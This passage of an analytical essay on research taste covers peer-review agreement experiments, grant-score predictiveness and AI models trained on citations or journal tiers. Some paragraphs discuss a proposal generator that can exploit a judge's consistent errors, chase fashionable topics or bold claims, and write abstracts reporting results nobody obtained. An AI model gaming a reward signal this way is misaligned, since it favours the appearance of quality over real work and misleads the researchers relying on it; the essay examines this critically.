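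The feedback is selective as well. The student who chooses the surviving bacteria will never find out how the other two projects would have gone. Other people's projects could provide some of the missing feedback, but journals publish far more successes than failures. A supervisor may even help cause the outcomes they predict, as the typhoid doctor did. If their favoured projects get the best students and most of the money, those projects will tend to succeed whether or not the supervisor chose well.

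An experienced scientist can therefore have tactical skill and feel just as sure about strategic choices, where they may lack skill. Kahneman and Klein mention a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that put physicists and mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. Physicists could easily have been placed in the first group for their skill at solving problems rather than choosing them.

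For big decisions of this kind, Kahneman and Klein like Klein's premortem method. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the project has been a disaster and take two minutes to write down why. People find more faults in a plan when told it has failed, and the exercise gives doubters a reason to speak. It brings out what the team already knows, but it can't supply missing experience.

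### Two committees and the same papers

If scientists can recognise good research, two groups of them should pick roughly the same papers. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning, has tested this twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

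| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The committees did better than chance, but in both years the result was closer to chance than to full agreement. Disagreement affects accepted papers more than these percentages suggest, because both committees reject most papers. In 2021 each committee accepted about 200 papers, but they agreed on only 99, so a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted, compared with 77% if decisions were random. The 2014 figure was also about half, although Cortes and Lawrence warn that with so few accepted papers, the true overlap could have been between about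 38% and 64%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers both reviewed and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Many of the other disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and asked for their views. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a faulty proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed, not because their tastes differed.

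Authors were no better at judging their own papers. In a survey at the same conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors of several papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Authors knew their work as well as anyone, so lack of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Journal reviewers also often disagree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of its measures was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.17. The same calculation for NeurIPS in 2021 gives about 0.35 (1 − 23.0/35.1), but that compares whole committees, whose decisions should be more consistent than a single reviewer's.

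These reviewers all judged finished papers, so the tests measure skill at recognising good work more than skill at choosing problems. A supervisor helping a student choose a problem has a harder job, because the results don't exist yet.

### Whether the scores predicted anything

Cortes and Lawrence went on to ask how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. They modelled each score as a sum,

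score = *f* + *b* + *e*

where *f* is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once generosity is removed from the scores, half of what remains is opinion that no other reviewer shares.

Averaging scores should help, because reviewers' personal opinions partly cancel out. With three independent reviewers per paper, the model implies a correlation of about 0.75 between two committees' average scores (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3)). The actual correlation was 0.55. This may be because reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and their scores move closer together, so part of *f* is the committee's opinion.

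Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence found that the correlation between quality score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That is a little generous, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and one rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Part of the difference between the two correlations also arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

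The best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was how confident reviewers said they were in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. If so, citations partly reflect clarity, which is one of several reasons they are an imperfect measure of importance.

Reviewing grant applications is closer to problem selection, since reviewers see a plan and must guess how it will turn out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best, and mostly funds them in order until the money runs out. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 137,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation, about 10 points, was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. To check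 whether the panels were just rewarding famous applicants, Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar records, degrees and institutions. The difference was still 14.8%, so the panels had apparently seen something in the proposals beyond the applicants' credentials.

A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this band, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant was picked from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score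 of 0, 17% produced no citations.

The results differ more because of how each team described them than because of the narrower band, although that band does leave out the weaker grants, which are easiest to tell apart from the rest. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A score one standard deviation worse is associated with 18.6% fewer citations. That is a drop of 54 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation in citations. Squaring that ratio gives the share of variation explained, (54/574)² ≈ 0.9%. The full range of scores therefore predicts how individual grants will do about as badly as the narrow band does.

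Restricting the scores to the band roughly halved their spread, which would normally weaken the correlation. But citations fell faster within the band, by 9.6 per point compared with about 5 over the full range. This fits Li and Agha's finding that scores were most informative among the best-reviewed grants.

Both conclusions are therefore right. An agency that funds thousands of grants will get noticeably more citations by following the scores, but the scores are very little help in predicting whether one proposal will do better than another. The studies include only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected proposals would have produced.

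### New ideas and nearby experts

A panel could have a decent average record and still mark down the most original proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 15 randomly assigned proposals each, out of 150, without knowing who had written them. The proposals were short statements of ideas and hypotheses about a disease, so this test is closer to problem selection than the conference reviews are.

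A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues used these keywords to measure how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own publications and how novel it was. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones. Because proposals were assigned at random, the evaluator's field must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. This complicates Polanyi's picture of scientists policing their neighbours' work, because a proposal's score depends partly on how close its evaluators' work is to it.

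Highly novel proposals also did badly. The estimated gap between the least and most novel was 2.67 points, and nearly all of it came from the most novel fifth. Below that level, a little more novelty raised the score. This result is weaker than the one about nearby experts, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It also depends heavily on adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's format. Without them, the gap was 0.25 points and not clearly different from zero.

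Even if the penalty for novelty is real, it might be deserved. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, and most new combinations of ideas probably do fail. A funder would want to know whether the few that succeed are valuable enough to make up for the failures, but nobody tracked the outcomes of these proposals.

### Papers that editors turned down or everyone ignored

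The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* reports that editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions before any outside expert reads them. CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science* reports that, in the same data, acceptance rates differed more by the authors' status, team size and topic than by gender. We can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether editors use reputation as a shortcut or well-known authors send better papers.

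Kyle Siler, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues checked how editorial decisions turned out at three leading medical journals. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts and rejected 946, and that other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones. The accepted papers earned more citations on average. Among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent out for review earned more than those they had rejected without review. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

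Accepted papers made up only 62 of the 819 that eventually appeared in print, or 7.6%. A random selection of that size would include about one of the top 14 on average, and would miss all of them about a third of the time. So the editors and reviewers showed no sign of being able to spot the biggest successes, or of being drawn to the wrong papers.

Sometimes a whole field overlooks a paper for decades. Researchers who study citations call this a "Sleeping Beauty". Earlier studies had found very few, but they relied on arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must go unnoticed. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided cut-offs by giving every paper a score. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they take how far the paper fell below the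 line and divide it by that year's citations (or by 1, if there were none). The score is the sum of these results. A paper that climbs steadily from 0 citations to 10 a year over a decade scores 0. One that gets none for nine years and then 10 in the tenth scores 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

Among 22 million papers, Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delayed recognition, with no gap between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties. Most papers scored low, but many of the extreme cases were first widely cited more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising data that have many variables, went largely unnoticed for over a century. Papers neglected for that long seldom gain recognition, though. Van Raan reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*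 (2015) that a rarely cited paper's chance of being recognised falls quickly as the years pass.

A scientist who ignored Pearson's paper in 1910 didn't necessarily misjudge it, because the method needs heavy calculation and there were no computers to do it. The method became more valuable when computers arrived, and good taste in research would not have revealed that in advance. Another extreme case of delayed recognition is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Although its authors were famous, physicists didn't take up the subject until they had a way to work on it. Such long delays also limit learning by feedback, because many of the people who judged these papers died before they could find out whether they were right.

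### Whether disagreement means there is nothing to judge

Someone could conclude from this that research quality doesn't exist, because experts would agree about it if it did. On this view, when one committee rejects half of what another accepts, both must be expressing personal preferences.

But people can have real knowledge and still apply it inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. For each clinician, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out a formula that imitated the weight they gave to each test scale. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only its clinician's own weighting, but applied it the same way every time, which removed the errors caused by the clinician's inconsistency.

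People also disagree more when the items they compare are close in quality. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* makes this point about grants. Its introduction describes seven earlier studies in which reviewers agreed moderately at best and sometimes not at all. Several of those studies had looked only at top applications, in one case the best 18%. Agreement was better when researchers used the full range of applications.

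Two committees would disagree somewhat about the best papers even if some papers really were better than others. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.59, as the average scores at NeurIPS did in 2021. The committees would share about half of their choices when accepting 23% of papers, but only about a quarter when accepting 3%. The actual NeurIPS committees shared about a ninth of their choices for talks, which is less than this simple model predicts, perhaps because they also considered which papers would interest a wide audience.

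Other evidence suggests that experts are reasonably good at screening out weaker work. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares manuscripts that one journal had rejected with the typical paper in the journal that eventually published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts earned only 40% as many citations. Many comparisons of this kind are unfair because publication in a famous journal can itself attract citations. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes a study of economics journals by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna that largely avoids this problem. Even among papers that the journals rejected, those with better reviews later earned more citations.

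The conference results fit the idea that experts can sort weak work from good but can't sort good from best. The NIH results fit it only partly. Li and Agha found that grants with better scores had more publications in the most cited 0.1%, and that the scores were no help in avoiding papers that hardly anyone cited. But their sample excluded most of the weak proposals, and the differences at the top were averages over thousands of grants. One committee choosing a few papers for talks would have little chance of detecting differences that small.

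Agreement among experts wouldn't prove them right. Two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, as Cortes and Lawrence point out. They prefer some inconsistency to a shared prejudice that excludes the same kind of paper every time, because an author whose paper is rejected by bad luck can submit it elsewhere.

Fang and colleagues suggest that funders could have reviewers identify the best 20% of applications, then use a lottery to choose which of those to fund. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. This would save reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can barely tell apart, but the funded research would earn fewer citations. Suppose an agency can fund only half of the applications in the top band. Funding the best-scored half would give an average score of about 5, where lower is better,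 and a lottery would give about 10. At 9.6 citations per point, the lottery would lose nearly 50 citations per grant. The true loss may be smaller, because papers of every kind earned more citations in later years, when the NIH was also funding only better-scored grants.

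## Citations as a stand-in for importance

The researchers who compared grant scores with later citations did so to check people's judgement. AI developers now also use citations to train models. A citation count is an unreliable guide to the importance of any one paper, but counts exist for millions of papers and are very easy to collect.

### The missing answer key

Language models have improved fastest at verifiable tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. The program can check millions of attempts without expert supervision, for example by running the model's code against tests or comparing its final answer with the correct one.

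Nobody can write a program that grades research taste. A project's outcome is known only years later and depends partly on luck, and there is no agreed way to score it.

The usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Most people can judge whether an answer is clear or polite, but comparing research directions takes experts, whose time is expensive. Experts also often disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did, so a model trained on the judgements of a few might learn mostly their personal opinions.

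In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The reward comes from signals that a research community produces as it works, in this case citations.

### Turning citations into a reward

Tong and colleagues define the potential impact of a paper *p* as its expected number of citations, added up over every year after publication:

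*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

Here *cₜ*(*p*) is the number of new citations paper *p* receives in year *t*. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to tell which of two papers has the higher impact and to propose ideas that would have a high impact. This is close to Poincaré's view that a fact matters in proportion to how much use people get from it. Their definition leaves out tractability, and they suggest that later work could add the feasibility of experiments.

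Future citations can't be counted yet, so the training uses the counts so far. Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv by the end of 2024, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 doesn't. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

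Scientific Judge is a model trained on these pairs. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and the training software scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the eight and dividing by their standard deviation. If six are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight are correct, they all score 0 and the pair has no effect on training.

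A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. There is no correct answer to compare this with, so the model writes several proposals and a small version of Scientific Judge compares every proposal with every other one, as in a round-robin tournament. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (number of proposals − 1)

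Four proposals make six comparisons, and each proposal takes part in three. A proposal earns the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so one that wins two of three earns 2/3. The actual training used eight proposals at a time, which makes 28 comparisons.

The average reward in a tournament is always one half, however good or bad the proposals are. Scientific Thinker therefore learns which of its ideas the judge ranks highest, but not when a whole batch isn't worth pursuing. It will also learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

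### How well the judge predicts citations

The most accurate version of Scientific Judge was trained from Qwen3-30B, an open model made by Alibaba. The table gives this version's scores on five sets of pairs not used in training.

| Reference answer | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
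| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any special training. The 1.1-point difference between it and the trained judge is about the size of the random error in either score, so it's too small to show which is better overall. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the trained judge did better in mathematics (89.7% against 84.8%) and physics (81.2% against 77.4%). Training on citations brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading model.

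These scores are stricter than ordinary pairwise accuracy because, as in Trehan and Chopra's test, a pair counts only if the model is right in both orders. Guessing therefore scores about 25%. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9% with training. Since 5.3% is far below chance, the untrained model must have been choosing mostly by position. Much of its gain may have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers, which has little to do with taste.

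The same problem affects the larger model's 13-point gain. When a model fails a pair, it may have been wrong in both orders or in just one. A strict score of 69.7% could therefore mean an ordinary pairwise accuracy anywhere from 69.7% to 84.9%, and a strict score of 82.7% could mean anything from 82.7% to 91.4%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so we can't tell from the strict scores alone how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from greater consistency.

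Memorization could also inflate the scores. Language models train on a great deal of web text before this training starts, and may have learned from it which older papers became famous. In one example, the judge preferred a 2015 paper on quantum algorithms and gave as a reason that thousands of later papers cite it, which takes no foresight. The 2025 papers are a better test, especially the 194 pairs posted between September and December, after Alibaba had released the Qwen3 models. On those pairs, the score rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, and memorization of the papers can't explain the rise.

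But Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the 2025 papers in those 194 pairs were less than a year old. The test shows that the judge can predict a paper's early reception. Tong and colleagues define impact over all future years, and early citations are only a partial guide to long-term impact.

Another possible explanation is prestige. The judge doesn't see authors' names, but a product name or writing style might still reveal a famous laboratory. To test this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, belonged to the same subfield and appeared in the same three months. They matched another 245 pairs more closely by topic, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs.

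That is good evidence against the idea that the judge learned only to spot well-known groups or popular subfields. It doesn't rule out subtler versions of that idea, because papers by the same professor can have different co-authors, and papers on the same topic can use more or less fashionable methods. Tong and colleagues accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

### Recognising success and choosing a problem

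Scientific Judge works from abstracts, which usually report what the researchers found, whereas a student choosing a project has no findings to read. Its task is therefore closer to recognising a good result than to selecting a problem. In one comparison it ranked a report on a new language model, Kimi k1.5, above a paper on formal verification, partly because of the report's claim that Kimi matched a leading OpenAI model on well-known tests, which nobody would have known before the work was done.

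In another comparison, it chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper about extracting information from documents, and mentioned the report's "brand power". Both predictions were correct, but neither would help a student decide what to work on.

Other researchers have tried removing the results. In *TastyBench*, an early-stage study posted on a web forum, the researchers looked at papers on reinforcement learning for language models from the first three months of 2024. They began with 200 papers that had at least 20 citations each, and kept the 38 that were about better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. For each one they fitted a straight line to its growing citation count over 15 months,

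citations after *t* months ≈ *a* + *b* × *t*

and ranked the papers by the slope *b*, which they call citation velocity. A language model then wrote a one-paragraph description of each paper's approach, leaving out the results. The models under test chose between pairs of descriptions, and the researchers turned those choices into a ranking with Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

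Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Telling them that only citation velocity mattered didn't help, and longer descriptions helped very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results.

The researchers concluded that these models don't have superhuman research taste, but thought it would be risky to call them worse than humans, since no human had taken the test. That caution is sensible, because 38 papers are too few to give precise scores. Two unrelated rankings of that length can easily have a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3. The test also left out every paper with fewer than 20 citations, and reviewers at NeurIPS did no better at predicting citations once the weaker papers were removed. The researchers add that citation velocity may partly reflect a team's computing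 power or its authors' fame, and that published papers mostly describe experiments that worked.

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that includes Scientific Judge. The researchers had a language model turn papers into "idea cards" that give the title, question, motivation, method and planned experiments, as if nobody had yet done the work. They paired papers that were very close in topic, had appeared within three months of each other, and differed in citation rate by a factor of at least two. Scientific Judge picked the more cited paper in 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. That was still the best result of the 23 existing systems tested on the full benchmark, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.8%.

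Scientific Judge did no better than chance (51.6%) when the reference answer was whether a conference had accepted the paper. It scored 88.5% on conference review scores in the table above, but for that test Tong and colleagues used only submissions from the top and bottom tenths of the ratings. The typical pair was about six points apart on a ten-point scale, and one pair matched a paper rated 10 with a paper rated 0. The judge was also given abstracts, which included the papers' results.

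In the test by Xin and colleagues, the results were gone, the papers were more alike, and the judge had to read a format it had never trained on. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, so the low score doesn't prove that the judge depends on results.

People and models can predict citations from ideas alone to some extent. In a pilot, two people read idea cards for 50 pairs of papers and agreed on which paper in each pair to choose. Their choice was the more cited paper in 84% of cases, though that figure could be off by about ten points either way, and they may have recognised some of the papers. Xin and colleagues also trained a small model on idea cards, using citations, review decisions and artificial examples, and it picked the more cited paper 72.4% of the time.

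Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also criticise the original training pairs because the two papers in a pair usually have different aims, so a model can do well by noticing which topic is popular or how impressively an abstract describes its results. They instead extract each paper's research goal and its idea for reaching it, without the findings, and train a model to sort ideas into five bands by citations per year. Their model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. However, each paper still supplies only one goal and one idea, so the model can predict citations partly from the popularity of the goal.

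### What citations count besides importance

A paper's citations depend on how useful it is and on how many people are writing papers that could use it. Suppose every paper that a method helps with cites it. A method that helps with a fifth of the papers in a field that publishes 500 a year gets 100 citations a year. One that helps with only one paper in fifty gets 200 if its field publishes 10,000. Pairing papers from the same subfield reduces the effect of field size but doesn't remove it, because a subfield as large as machine learning has both crowded topics and nearly empty ones.

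Citation counts also depend on the kind of paper. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) examines the features a language model uses to predict citations. One group of features separates surveys and literature reviews, which tend to get more citations, from other papers. A second group identifies timely topics. Both groups are closely related to how easily people find a paper. A third reflects specialised academic language and is harder to interpret. A survey can be very useful to its readers, but few people would call it more important than the discoveries it describes.

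*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes a study of 4.3 million papers in which longer abstracts went with more citations in almost all of more than 1,500 journals, possibly because longer abstracts tell readers more. A judge that reads only abstracts also has to take their claims on trust. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that a model scoring abstracts can detect a claim of originality but can't verify it.

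These cues are legitimate for a model that only has to predict citations. They cause trouble when a second model is trained to maximize the predicted citations, because it can get a higher reward by choosing a fashionable topic or making bolder claims, without having a better idea. If many researchers took advice from such a model, they would crowd into the same popular topics.

Citations also come late for some papers, occasionally by decades. People may use a result without citing it, as when a hospital adopts a new treatment. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) notes that citation measures mainly capture influence on other scholars rather than the quality of the research, and suggests this is one reason the measures agree only moderately with expert judgement.

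Better ways of counting citations would fix some of these faults. *MIRAI* (2026) describes a model by Weis and Jacobson that predicts a time-rescaled version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a citation more weight when it comes from a paper that is itself well cited, and the rescaling adjusts for a paper's age. The resulting score captures long-term influence better than a simple count, but it still depends on who chose to write about the subject.

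Tong and colleagues agree that citations are imperfect and that some excellent papers get few at first. They base their defence on the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. On this view, citations are useful because they combine the decisions of many researchers who needed the work. That is a fair reason to prefer them to one expert's opinion, but scientists often cite a paper out of habit or to criticise it, so a citation isn't always a favourable verdict.

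They also point out that the judge got better at predicting review scores and online attention, although it had trained only on citations. The improvement on review scores supports them, at least for papers that are far apart in quality. The improvement on online attention could equally support their critics, because a model that had learned what gets noticed would also get better at predicting it. The attention score counts mentions in places such as news stories, blogs and social media, and Tong and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't measure scientific quality.

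### Who judged the new ideas

Scientific Thinker is harder to test because its ideas have no citations. Tong and colleagues gave the trained model and its untrained version the same 200 papers and compared the follow-up studies they proposed. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided by majority vote which proposal was better. The trained version of the 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period.

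The three judges predicted which proposal would get more citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts compared the proposals and nobody carried them out. They defend the method by reporting that the same majority vote scored 84.4% on their test of real papers. Those papers had real results, but Scientific Thinker has to write its proposal as a finished abstract, so it describes results that don't exist. One of its abstracts introduces MarketFlow, a system for financial reasoning, and reports that it makes fewer errors than existing models, although nobody had built it.

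The judges' reasons are also worrying. Gemini 3 Pro preferred one proposal partly because it was "better-branded", and praised MarketFlow for its "trending" methods. Branding and trendiness may well predict citations, but they are poor reasons to spend three years on a project.

Tong and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter model using tournaments judged by an ordinary language model that had never trained on citation pairs. The resulting model won 73.0% of its contests with the untrained version, compared with 81.5% for the model trained using Scientific Judge. Evenly matched models would each win 50%, so most of the improvement came from having a language model judge the tournaments, whether or not it had trained on citations. The citation training did add something, and the difference was larger on the later starting papers, at 70.5% against 83.0%.

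The trained model also competed against the three language models that served as judges. It won 61.0% of its contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Kale and colleagues trained an idea generator on their own citation predictions and met the same difficulty. For each research goal, a language model judged whether the generated idea was impactful by comparing it with the idea from the real paper. By majority vote of three models, the share of impactful ideas rose from 31% before training to 52% after. But GPT-4.1 rated 82% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 20% that way. Both models' ratings improved with training, which is some reassurance about the direction of the change, but they are too far apart to give a usable estimate of how many of the ideas are good.

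Other developers already use Scientific Judge to evaluate AI-written research proposals. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), it compares them with reconstructions of proposals that the US National Science Foundation funded, and predicts which would lead to more citations. Results from Xin and colleagues are a reason for caution. On 50 pairs that each contained one human idea and one AI idea, Scientific Judge agreed with two experts only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

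### Learning from journals instead of citations

Editors and reviewers have to judge a paper before it has any citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that these judgements are therefore better to learn from than citations. They object that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Their reference answer is the rank of the journal that published a paper, on a four-tier scale from "exceptional" to "limited".

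The study covered eight social sciences. A language model reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Small models were then trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, each labelled with its tier. They learned through supervised fine-tuning to produce the right label without written reasoning. On new pitches from articles published after June 2025, the best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

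In management research, Gong and colleagues also compared the models with people. The best trained model scored 59.2%, while eleven leading language models averaged 31.1% without training. The 48 journal editors and editorial board members who took part averaged 36.2%, and their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the pitches that had a clear winner.

The trained models clearly learned something that the editors couldn't report from a pitch alone, but it's less clear that this was taste. The models had seen thousands of labelled examples, while each editor rated eight pitches without such practice. The labels also rate the journal rather than the article, so a brilliant article in a modest journal counts as modest. If the top journals in a field prefer certain topics or theories, a model can score well by learning those preferences.

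Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models without the extra training would have done better, since their pretraining data already includes plenty about which journals are prestigious. This isn't convincing, because the extra training could teach a model which cues matter. Their better evidence comes from cutting the pitches down to short statements of the idea, which removes much of the wording. A trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had apparently relied on the fuller text.

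The untrained models scored poorly partly because of how they used the tier labels. Six of the eleven never called any pitch "limited", so they got every pitch in the lowest tier wrong. When Gong and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time, although it had named the correct tier for only 38.8% of pitches. The trained GPT-4.1 reached 84.3% on the same pairs, up from 76.0% before training. Leading models could evidently often tell which pitches belonged in better journals, but not where one tier ended and the next began. The editors may have had the same problem, since they agreed more about the order of the pitches than about their exact tiers.

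Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in writing before answering. It scored 40.3% in management, below all the models that had learned the labels directly. Gong and colleagues think this is because taste is tacit knowledge, which is easier to learn from examples than from explanations. That explanation would fit Polanyi's account, but the result comes from one training set-up in one field, and Scientific Judge learned to predict citations while writing out its reasons.

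Journal rank is also less independent of citations than their argument suggests. In management, the researchers and other experts assigned the tiers. In the other seven fields, experts proposed the tiers and the researchers checked them against recognised journal lists and measures of citation impact, so a model trained on these tiers partly learns which journals get cited.

The standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, against 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to top journals becoming harder to get into. Regular retraining would correct for that, but not for good ideas that journals rejected, because the training data contain only accepted articles.

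## Agreement with experienced researchers as the measure

Citations and journal ranks can help judge a paper only after it is written, so a student choosing between projects would ask an experienced researcher instead. AI developers can also use expert judgement to test a model, by showing it two research proposals and checking whether it prefers the one that experts prefer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test of this kind for AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check today which proposal was right. Developers who want to automate the research still need to know whether a model can tell a promising proposal from a poor one. Baig and colleagues concluded that human judgement had to serve as the reference answer. Experts often disagree, so the team looked for pairs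 of proposals on which experts agree.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

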